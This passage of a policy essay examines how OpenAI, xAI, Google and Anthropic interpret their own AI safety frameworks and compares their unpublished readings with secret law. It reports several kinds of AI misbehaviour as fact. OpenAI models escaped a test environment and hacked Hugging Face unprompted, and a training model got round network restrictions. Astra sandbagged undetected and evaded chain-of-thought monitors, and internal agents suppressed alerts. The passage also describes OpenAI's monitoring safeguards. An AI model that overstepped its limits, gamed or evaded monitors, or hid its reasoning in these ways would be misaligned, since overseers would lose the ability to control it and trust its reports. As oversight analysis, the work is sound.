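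His doubt applies only to the first test, because the second does not mention severity. The critics have a stronger case on the second test. In the table's description of the risk, OpenAI gives attacks involving "novel zero-days" as an example of novel operations. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so they had even less direction than the test assumes. The critics' case is weakest on whether the targets were "hardened". California, which sued OpenAI over the incident in November, calls the test environment "flawed and exploitable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the state is right, the escape reflects OpenAI's security more than the models' ability, and the argument depends more on Hugging Face's own defences.

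OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the July test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. This helps the company argue that its customers were safe, but it is irrelevant to the threshold because the framework measures what a model can do when it almost never refuses.

In August OpenAI confirmed that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, but it gave no level for the unreleased model. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implied that the July model had fallen short, but it did not explain why. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had told Nolan that if this incident did not cross the line, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. An explanation would have shown which words in the test the July model did not meet.

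### How OpenAI decided that Astra qualified

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which had played no part in the July incident. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results.

In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because of the same kind of doubt about whether it had reached that level. This time, OpenAI emphasised that the assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified Astra as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened security at once but postponed the classification, which is the clearest trigger for the duty to halt.

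OpenAI published its evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days while doing so. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

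The last result settles Johnston's question about severity, at least for Astra. The word "many" is harder to satisfy. Besides the V8 flaws, OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system. It did not say how many systems Astra could defeat or which of the two tests the model had passed. In its summary, OpenAI wrote that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This wording resembles the first test but leaves out severity, replaces "critical" with "well-protected", and allows for some human help.

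OpenAI read the threshold cautiously, against its commercial interest, and published enough for others to examine the decision. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have used the same evidence to argue that Astra fell short of it. The framework allows OpenAI's cautious reading because it calls for "holistic judgment" about all the evidence. How much such caution burdens the company depends on what it then has to do.

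### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI's fullest account of its pauses is *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). The table also draws on the company's posts of 7 August and 1 September. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results.

| Time | Paused or held back | Continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
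| After the July incident | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access; two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some training for Astra | Code execution by a more limited route, then smaller-scale training under stricter controls |
| 7 August | Astra activities that did not meet new security controls | Astra activities that met them |
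| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run; a "significant number" of Astra workloads | Some Astra training and evaluation; smaller runs to test safeguards |
| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which was for future versions of Astra |
| 3 September | Advanced cyber features, except for a small group of testers | Release of the model |

This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI reported that the pauses and new controls brought great costs and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring a model added about 20% to the computing needed to run it. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules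 after AI agents hacked startup*).

But "halt further development" seems to require more. On the strictest reading, OpenAI had to stop all work on Astra. A more practical reading would let it run the model to test it and design safeguards, but would forbid training that made the model more capable. OpenAI instead decided what to pause workload by workload, and any training run that met the new controls could go ahead. None of its three posts repeats the word "halt", and on 7 August it spoke of slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

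There is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's approach. The row requires a halt only until the company has specified its standards, so work that meets them can continue afterwards. Also, OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical when it restarted the large run on 28 August, so on a literal reading the duty to halt did not apply. When it made the classification four days later, it considered the new requirements to be in place.

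On that reading, the duty might never have an effect. A developer could wait to classify a model until its safeguards were ready, announce both together, and never halt. It would make more sense for the duty to begin when OpenAI cannot rule out that a model is Critical, as its duties at the High level did in February. The framework gives this some support, because it requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical.

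OpenAI stopped more completely a few weeks later. On 20 September, a model in training got round the company's network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### Had OpenAI "specified" a Critical standard?

The clause requires only that the standard be "specified." OpenAI has to write it down, but an internal document would be enough. The clause does not require OpenAI to meet the standard before resuming work, but a separate rule does require safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development.

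OpenAI published details of its safeguards before restarting the large run. On 18 August it wrote that it now required stronger isolation for code written by models, and that it had designed its networks so that a single breach would not give a model access to the internet. Automated detectors would examine a model's internal activity at every step. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

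These measures are much more concrete than anything in the Critical row. But OpenAI did not call them a Critical standard, and it had only "started implementing" some of the security requirements. It also did not state how much risk could remain once the measures were in place. For the large run, it wrote that it had set "higher bars" for safety and security, but it did not detail the requirements. The framework linked from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* was still the April 2025 version.

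OpenAI therefore resumed the work and released the model without publishing a standard labelled Critical, and apparently without first making the update it had expected to make. It may have written a full standard internally, which would arguably have complied with the clause, but outsiders cannot check whether such a document existed by 28 August or what it required.

### Were the risks "sufficiently minimized"?

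OpenAI stated on 1 September that it believed Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. Its main figures compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of forbidden cyber requests designed to get past the model's training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to break into nearby systems instead of solving the assigned task | 56% of tests | None |
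| Warnings of more serious misaligned behaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber features and added monitoring that could stop the model if it seemed to be acting without authority. It concluded from retrospective tests that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. When it later replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*).

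These results are good evidence that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in the situations OpenAI tested, but weaker evidence that the remaining risk is small enough. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the disguised cyber requests, although other filters might catch some of them. OpenAI modelled the break-in test on the July incident, so a model could do well on it and still misbehave elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

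OpenAI's own findings about monitoring are more troubling. The company watches for misconduct partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

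OpenAI answered that it had mostly found this by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated restrictions less often overall. That is a fair reason to think Astra is less likely to try. But the framework requires the safety argument for a High or Critical model to hold up against any ability OpenAI discovers to undermine safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the overview that it was still investigating what the findings implied.

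California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, challenged OpenAI's safeguards more broadly in a lawsuit filed on 16 November, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate protection and misled the public about it. The state says OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The Associated Press reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's discovery in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state had singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

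No court has yet tested these allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the state's claims as public nuisance and unfair competition, so a judge might decide the case without ruling on what "halt" means. SB 53 may not settle the question either. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 as its framework under that law, so a breach of the *Preparedness Framework* would not automatically breach SB 53.

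### The autonomy argument after July

In February OpenAI justified releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed misalignment safeguards by arguing that the model had shown no long-range autonomy. It cannot make that argument for the models in the July incident, which continued for more than a day after escaping and completed a real cyberattack that nobody had directed. This is very close to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so even on its own reading, it would need the safeguards to deploy such a model internally on a large scale.

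OpenAI could still argue that a test is not an "internal deployment". The wording allows this, but the result would be odd, because a rule meant to stop models from escaping control would not apply to testing, where two models did escape. OpenAI conceded on 18 August that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

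The incident shows the danger of waiting for evidence of an ability that OpenAI had no robust way to measure, because some of the clearest evidence in this case came from an attack on another company. It does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, since the July models were newer and more capable.

OpenAI does not seem to have abandoned its February reading. In Astra's system card, it said the framework required internal safeguards "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model whether or not the model is autonomous, so OpenAI did not need to cite autonomy. It may have done so only to explain the danger. But if it still treats autonomy as a condition, OpenAI could exempt a future High model that seems less autonomous, as it did GPT-5.3-Codex.

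### The promised rewrite

OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. eWeek reported that month that the company had already rewritten it, but OpenAI promised in its post only that it "will evolve" the document. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published a revised version.

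OpenAI had published other accounts of its new practices. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument like those the nuclear and aviation industries use. OpenAI wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. It also confirmed that it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

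This approach could be stricter than the Critical row, which lets development continue until OpenAI finds that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the newer approach, OpenAI needs a safety argument before it continues. But OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and has not explained how they affect the duty to halt.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity score would leave less room for argument than the phrase "many hardened"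 systems, but developers would still have to agree on which safeguards were sufficient at each score.

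## How have Anthropic, Google and xAI read their own commitments?

Other developers have also had to apply their safety frameworks to awkward cases. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a model that exceeded a numerical limit in the company's framework. Google released a much more capable version of a model and at first relied on safety tests of an older version. Anthropic changed its rules, once just before a major release. Critics accused all three of breaking or weakening promises, but only some of these disputes were about what a clause meant.

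### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In a *Risk Management Framework* dated 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made deployment depend on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The MASK benchmark compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI counts a model as dishonest on a question if the model explicitly contradicts a belief it holds consistently. The limit is one of the company's rules on loss of control and has no exception for particular kinds of model.

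Six days later, xAI reported in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that a new coding model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company suggested that its safety training, which taught the model to answer any request that did not clearly express a prohibited aim, might be partly responsible. It argued that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", since it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

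This argument has some merit. MASK tests whether a model lies in conversation, and xAI ran it without the software a coding agent normally uses. A model might lie readily in an invented dialogue and still report honestly that its code had failed a test. But xAI also wrote in the card that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the same tests it ran on Grok 4, its main model.

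The argument is even weaker for loss of control. xAI set the limit because it thinks deception may make AI harder to control, and a model that runs programs and edits files can do more damage by deceiving people than one that only talks. Gallagher makes this objection, as does the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The post also calls the 50% limit "comically bad".

Gallagher describes xAI as arguing that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, but xAI did not claim this and never mentioned the threshold in the card. It gave a reason to think a high score was harmless, which would justify changing the rule but does not explain how the rule could permit the release. xAI might have argued that "system deployment" meant the model together with its coding software, so a test of the model alone did not count, but it did not. It also offered customers direct access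 to the model.

The case is therefore best classified as an alleged breach, and the evidence is strong because both numbers come from xAI. AI Lab Watch, a group that tracks developers' safety practices, pointed out the discrepancy. The Information reported it the week California's governor signed SB 53, quoting the group's head, Zach Stein-Perlman, who accused xAI of violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". xAI had published the score, but its model card did not mention the limit.

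xAI had an opportunity to add an exception that December, when it replaced the framework with one written to comply with SB 53. Instead, xAI (2025) repeated the MASK limit word for word. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside it. By the time of xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April, the company was measuring honesty with a modified version of MASK. Such a change can alter what a limit allows without changing its wording, because 50% is a looser standard on an easier test.

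In June, xAI (2026) published a framework whose rules for accepting risk contain no MASK limit. The company's final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This change makes a breach much harder to detect, because nobody outside xAI can check a model's score against an overall judgment. In 2025, AI Lab Watch needed only to compare two percentages.

### Google's Deep Think update

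Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It requires another for a later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but sets no numerical threshold for either. Google explained that such a change might alter the model's risks or undermine the company's reasons for accepting them.

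On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models reason longer about hard problems. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no safety results with the update. Nathan Calvin of Encode publicly asked whether he had missed the system card.

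Google then changed its explanation. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the company's existing evaluations applied. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* had described those evaluations the previous November. In a second reply, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch.

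A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the new Deep Think, so the spokesperson's first answer had relied on tests of a different model. According to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected its statement and settled on the position that the update did not technically trigger the framework's requirements. Google said it had done extra testing anyway and would share the results soon.

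That position is hard to reconcile with the text. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was a new frontier model, Google had to assess it whatever its scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series", so Google could reasonably have treated it as a later version of an existing model. In that case, whether Google had to assess it depended on whether its performance had materially increased, and its score on a prominent reasoning test had more than doubled.

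Google's best textual defence is that the framework allowed it to skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". Solving abstract puzzles is also very different from helping someone make a weapon, so a large improvement on ARC-AGI-2 need not mean a large increase in severe risk. Even so, Google used general tests, including tests of reasoning, to decide whether a new version needed an assessment, and those tests were meant to catch jumps of this size.

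Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, offered a broader defence while people still believed that Deep Think ran on the older model. He argued that a model's abilities depend on how much computing power it uses for each answer, and that anyone willing to pay for more could already outperform Deep Think by building a system around an existing model. On this view, developers should test each model as if a user might spend, say, $1,000 on a single question, and if Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, Deep Think would have added little new risk.

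thezvi replied that Google needed more testing either way. If outsiders could already match Google's method, the company should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar method before releasing it. If they could not, Deep Think needed tests of its own. He added that a ready-made product gives dangerous abilities to people who would not know how to build the system themselves. Brown's defence lost most of its force when it emerged that the underlying model had changed.

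The update probably did not add much danger. thezvi reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached some of Google's alert thresholds, which warn that a dangerous capability may be near, but Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the same ones. Google also found that, given its extra cost, Deep Think mode looked no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google may have complied with its rule, which requires it to conduct an assessment but not to publish it on the day of release. If its additional evaluations covered severe risks and took place before 12 February, Google did what its critics said the framework required. Its replies, as Gallagher and thezvi report them, do not establish either point. Google did act on a reading under which the update needed no new assessment, and outsiders learned of this reading only by asking.

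Two months later, Google changed the clause. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of a more capable version only if "we believe" the improvement could materially undermine the justification for accepting the model's risks. This concern was the reason for the rule in the earlier text, but it is now a condition, and Google decides whether a model meets it. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was also about whether a statement about risk limited the duty beside it, but Google rewrote its rule to include the condition.

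The new wording fits the position Google had taken in February, but the company did not draw attention to it. Google's change log records only that it had "included more detail on our risk management process". Stelling and colleagues had warned that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment. Google did provide a log, but readers still had to compare the two versions to find the new condition. One outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the clearer account of when Google reassesses new versions, although that account also describes a narrower duty.

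### Does an "experimental" release count?

A year earlier, Google had relied on a different distinction, between experimental releases and other releases. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, and it published the model card about three weeks later. A Google product director told the news site TechCrunch that the company had tested the model for safety but had not published a card because it considered the release experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit.

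Google's distinction makes sense for a small trial. Giving 50 selected researchers access exposes a model to far fewer potential attackers than a general release does, and the company may learn things from the trial that belong in its safety report. This reasoning depends on how many people have access and how well the company knows them, so it does not apply to a model that the public can use, whatever the company calls it.

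Google's 2026 framework supports the critics. It defines an external deployment as a release to anyone outside Google, and it lets the company skip the full capability assessment only for low-risk cases, such as a release "to a small number of trusted testers". A public release would not qualify merely because Google called it experimental. This interpretation is published, but Google wrote it a year after the dispute. In 2025 it had acted on a reading that became public when a journalist asked about the missing card.

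### What Anthropic changed and what it interpreted

Anthropic used sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The security part of ASL-3 was meant to stop people from stealing the weights of a model that could help make dangerous weapons. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under this standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who already had access to the systems that process the weights.

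The timing suggests that Anthropic may have changed the standard because it could not meet the old one, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic may also have concluded that no developer could yet stop such an employee. Either way, this was an amendment, because Anthropic published the new text. If it had kept the old wording and decided in a private memo that "insiders" excluded people with this kind of access, the weights would have been equally exposed, but critics would have had no published change to object to.

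Anthropic interpreted a rule without changing it when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model did so well on most of the relevant automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to show it was below the threshold. So the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that three months of work on the tools around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

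The participants knew the work well, which makes their opinions useful, but there were only 16 of them. Even if one in ten of Anthropic's staff had thought the model qualified, a random sample of 16 would have included none of those people about 19% of the time (0.9^16). The participants were also judging their own employer's model, which would have needed stronger safeguards if they had answered differently.

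The wording of the survey question also contained an interpretation, since "drop-in replacement" implies a model that can take over a whole job with little adjustment. A model that did 90% of a researcher's tasks and needed a person for the rest would not qualify, even though a company with such a model might need far fewer researchers. This reading suits a threshold of full automation. Anthropic published the wording along with the result, so readers could see what the staff had been asked to judge.

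Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect the same month, includes a different measure of AI's effect on research: whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. The footnote that defines this phrase is also a published interpretation, and the measure depends less on the opinions of a few employees.

It still leaves Anthropic with choices. Suppose a model's score on some broad index normally rises by 10 points a year, then rises by 7 points in four months. That is slightly more than double the usual rate, but Anthropic would have to decide whether four months was long enough to count, and how much of the rise came from AI doing research rather than other causes, such as additional computing power. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could wait for more data or attribute the rise to its human researchers.

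### The pressure to find that a model falls short

Version 3.0 also removed Anthropic's commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave one explanation. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic found that a model had crossed certain thresholds, it might have to slow down while its competitors continued.

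Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His account deserves weight because he knew the policy from the inside and was admitting a weakness in something he had helped create. But he was also defending Anthropic's decision to abandon the commitment, and outsiders cannot check whether the company's past decisions were reasonable without seeing how it made them.

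The pressure he describes could affect interpretations as well as determinations. A team that wants to release a model can conclude that the evidence falls short of the threshold, or it can decide that the threshold is higher than it first appeared. The second decision may be more useful to the company because it also applies to later models. The pressure could affect even a careful team, since its members may examine an unwelcome test result more closely than a welcome one without noticing.

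Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments on its own while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

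Removing the commitment does reduce the pressure to misjudge a model, because less depends on the assessment, but it also removes much of the protection that made the assessment important. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework and its commitment to third-party audits, but urged the company to reverse a change it made in version 3.0. The institute concluded that developers' frameworks in general had "weak teeth", partly because some lacked numerical thresholds and some did not make clear who decides.

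Version 3.0 was a very public amendment. Gallagher nevertheless considers Anthropic's case the most important of those she examined, because current laws do not stop a company from weakening its own rules. She also criticises Anthropic for placing its legal commitments in a separate, less detailed document.

### How to classify the cases

Some of these classifications are uncertain because they depend on internal records. The last column gives the evidence that would change them.

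| Case | Best classification | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's coding model, August 2025 | Alleged breach | A record from before the release that limited the MASK rule to general assistants |
| Google's Deep Think update, February 2026 | Unpublished interpretation, followed by an amendment in April | Proof of a full assessment before the release, which would show compliance, or proof that nobody had considered the rule, which would suggest a breach |
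| Google's "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Unpublished interpretation | Evidence that staff first used the label as an excuse after the release |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, May 2025 | Amendment | Nothing likely, because the text changed |
| Anthropic's staff survey, February 2026 | Published interpretation, combined with a determination | Evidence that Anthropic used a different test internally |
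| Anthropic's definition of doubled progress, 2026 | Published interpretation | Evidence that Anthropic measured progress in a way that contradicted the footnote |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Amendment | Nothing likely, because the text changed |

Only the two Google cases resemble OpenAI's dispute over misalignment safeguards, in which a developer relied on a reading that outsiders could not have found in the published rule. Gallagher also groups the Deep Think and GPT-5.3-Codex cases under the heading "Evading the rules", which implies a motive that neither case establishes. Google might have had a settled view of what "material" meant, or its staff might have been confused about which model they were discussing.

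### When developers chose the stricter reading

Google had treated earlier versions of Deep Think more cautiously. In August 2025 it published a separate document for one of them, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025). When it launched Gemini 3 that November, it held back the Deep Think version for further safety testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Google could have argued both times that Deep Think was only a mode of a model it had already tested. Its earlier caution makes its position in February 2026 harder to defend, because it had already shown that it could test and document the mode separately.

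xAI also chose a broad reading of one duty in the case where it exceeded its limit. It could have decided that tests designed for a general assistant were unnecessary for a coding model, and then there would have been no score of 71.9% for anyone to find. Instead it ran most of the same tests as for Grok 4 because people could use the new model for chat. Critics were able to catch xAI partly because it had been thorough about testing and open about the result.

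Anthropic made a different kind of decision when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, as did OpenAI when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Both companies resolved doubts about a model in favour of safety, but neither had to read the threshold more strictly to do so. In the same month that Anthropic took this precaution, it narrowed the security standard that Opus 4 had to meet.

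## Are these company readings like secret law?

Google and OpenAI have each acted on a reading of a safety rule when outsiders could not see that reading. The US government did the same with Section 215 for seven years. But some objections to secret law apply only to governments, so the companies do not automatically deserve the same criticism.

### What is wrong with secret law

Goitein sorts the objections to secret law into philosophical, constitutional and practical ones. The philosophical objection is that a rule gets its authority partly from being public. Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. The legal theorist Lon Fuller went further and denied that a secret rule is law at all. He admitted that few citizens look up the law, but thought it worth publishing even if only one in a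 hundred did, because those readers could criticise it and notice when officials ignored it.

Goitein also argues that secret law violates the US Constitution, because voters cannot hold representatives accountable for rules they cannot read. The Supreme Court has not accepted this argument, and it would not apply to companies.

The practical objections to secret law are easier to test against the company cases. They are that people cannot know the rule, legislators cannot correct it, and nobody opposes the reading when officials adopt it. McNeal found all three problems in the Section 215 reading, and blamed the system Congress had created more than the lawyers who used it.

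Dakota Rudesill takes a more tolerant view. In the abstract of his 2015 article, reproduced by beSpacific, he finds the allegation of secret law "well founded in all three branches" of government. But according to a Just Security reply, *Secret Law, Targeting, and the Problem of Standards*, he accepts that some secret law will exist and wants the government to control it better. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016), he suggested that the Justice Department could announce each new secret opinion, so that citizens could ask Congress to review it. On this view, a hidden reading is more tolerable if people know it exists.

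### Could people know the rule?

Nobody could have guessed the government's reading of "relevant" from the statute. OpenAI's reading of its rule on misalignment safeguards was easier to anticipate, since a critic had raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote. But the critic could tell only that the words allowed two meanings. Outsiders learned which one OpenAI had chosen when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which its staff were already using.

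Google's reading was harder to guess. Its framework required a new assessment after "a material increase in performance", and most readers would have expected a doubled score on a prominent reasoning test to count. Google explained its position only after people asked about the missing safety report. Neither company had announced beforehand that it was relying on an unpublished reading, so neither met even Rudesill's modest standard.

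The objection does not apply to xAI, which offered no reading. xAI may have broken a promise, but it published both its limit on dishonesty and the score that exceeded the limit, so anyone could know the rule and see that the model had failed to meet it.

Critics discovered Google's reading within weeks of the release that depended on it, while the government's reading of Section 215 stayed hidden for years. This comparison probably makes the companies look more open than they are, because it leaves out any readings that critics haven't found.

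### Could anyone correct the reading?

Congress changed Section 215 only after the leak, which Goitein treats as evidence that secrecy had been blocking the ordinary democratic process.

An AI company has no exact equivalent of Congress. OpenAI's leaders are responsible for both the framework and how the company applies it, so the company's reading did not mislead the people who wrote the rule the way the government's reading misled legislators. But it could mislead people outside the company, including the officials who had to decide whether self-written rules were enough. California's legislators chose to make large developers follow their own frameworks. They cannot tell whether that choice is working unless they know how developers read those frameworks.

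Legislators may not be eager to find out how companies read their safety commitments. McNeal suspects that members of Congress liked having the FISC because they could blame it when surveillance went too far or not far enough. A legislature that lets companies write their own safety rules can similarly blame the companies.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. In Rudesill's terms, the undisclosed incidents would be secret facts. A complete list of them would help a regulator judge how dangerous the tests were, but the regulator would still have to ask OpenAI what it means by "large-scale internal deployment".

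### Did anyone argue against it?

Goitein contrasts the FISC with the ordinary federal courts, where about 670 trial judges in 94 districts hear opposing parties and 13 appeals courts review their decisions. Someone in that system is likely to challenge one judge's mistake. At the FISC, before the reforms of 2015, one court usually heard only one party, and the case ended if that party won.

McNeal describes how government lawyers told the court in 2006 that even if most of the phone records were not relevant, it could still approve the collection by weighing the government's interest in preventing attacks against a small intrusion on privacy. No opponent was there to answer that Congress had already weighed those interests when it required the records to be relevant, and that the lawyers were asking the judge to remove the requirement.

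In the known company decisions, no outsider argued the other side either. OpenAI's employees could raise concerns about a reading, but the company's leadership appoints the safety group that advises on it. The people deciding whether to release a model usually work for the company that will sell it. In that respect the arrangement is worse than the FISC, whose judges have life tenure and gain nothing personally when they rule for the NSA.

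But once a company reveals its reading, critics can respond almost immediately. Within five days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The first public judicial explanation of the phone records programme came seven years after its first court order.

### The case against the comparison

A defender of the companies could accept all of this and still reject the comparison, because a safety framework does not give a company any power. The NSA needed a law to authorise its collection, so a broad reading of Section 215 gave it authority it would otherwise have lacked. OpenAI could have released models without its *Preparedness Framework*. By reading the framework narrowly, it regained some of the freedom it had given up by adopting it.

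The companies also wrote the commitments they interpret. Government lawyers took a decision that belonged to Congress when they stretched the word "relevant". OpenAI doesn't take a decision from anyone else by interpreting its own rule, and its employees may have real evidence of what they meant. OpenAI could also have deleted the rule, so it seems strange to accuse the company of usurping power when it reads the rule narrowly.

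A framework doesn't coerce anyone either. Phone companies had to obey the FISC's orders, and their customers could not refuse to have their records collected. Nobody has to buy an AI product, and the company cannot punish the public under its safety rules. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whom Goitein discusses, argues that secret law also harms people who will never be subject to it, because a country's laws express what its members collectively stand for. A citizen has that kind of stake in whether her government permits torture, but she is not a member of xAI in the same sense.

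Companies often publish their readings. OpenAI explained its view of the misalignment rule in a system card, and Anthropic published the wording of the staff survey it used to judge whether Claude could replace a researcher. Critics could quote and attack both documents. Senator Wyden, by contrast, could warn that a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act existed but could not reveal it. An OpenAI employee who disclosed an internal definition might lose her job or be sued over confidentiality, but she would not ordinarily be committing a crime.

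These are good arguments, and the first shows that an internal reading of a purely voluntary framework is not secret law in the full sense. Some of the others are weaker than they seem. A company's right to amend its rule makes a silent reinterpretation harder to excuse, because the company could have published the change. A system card may reveal a reading only after the company has acted on it. People who avoid a company's products can still be harmed by its mistakes. Hugging Face, for example, did not agree to take part in the test during which OpenAI's models attacked it.

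### When the law requires a company to follow its framework

The argument about power is weaker where a statute makes the framework binding, as SB 53 does. Whether a release is lawful can then depend on how the developer reads its framework, so the reading concerns more than a voluntary promise.

OpenAI's freedom to rewrite the framework is also a weaker defence, because the company has promised to publish and justify material changes to the text but not new readings of it. The public still has no duties under the framework, but the state's power to protect people now depends partly on definitions the company supplies.

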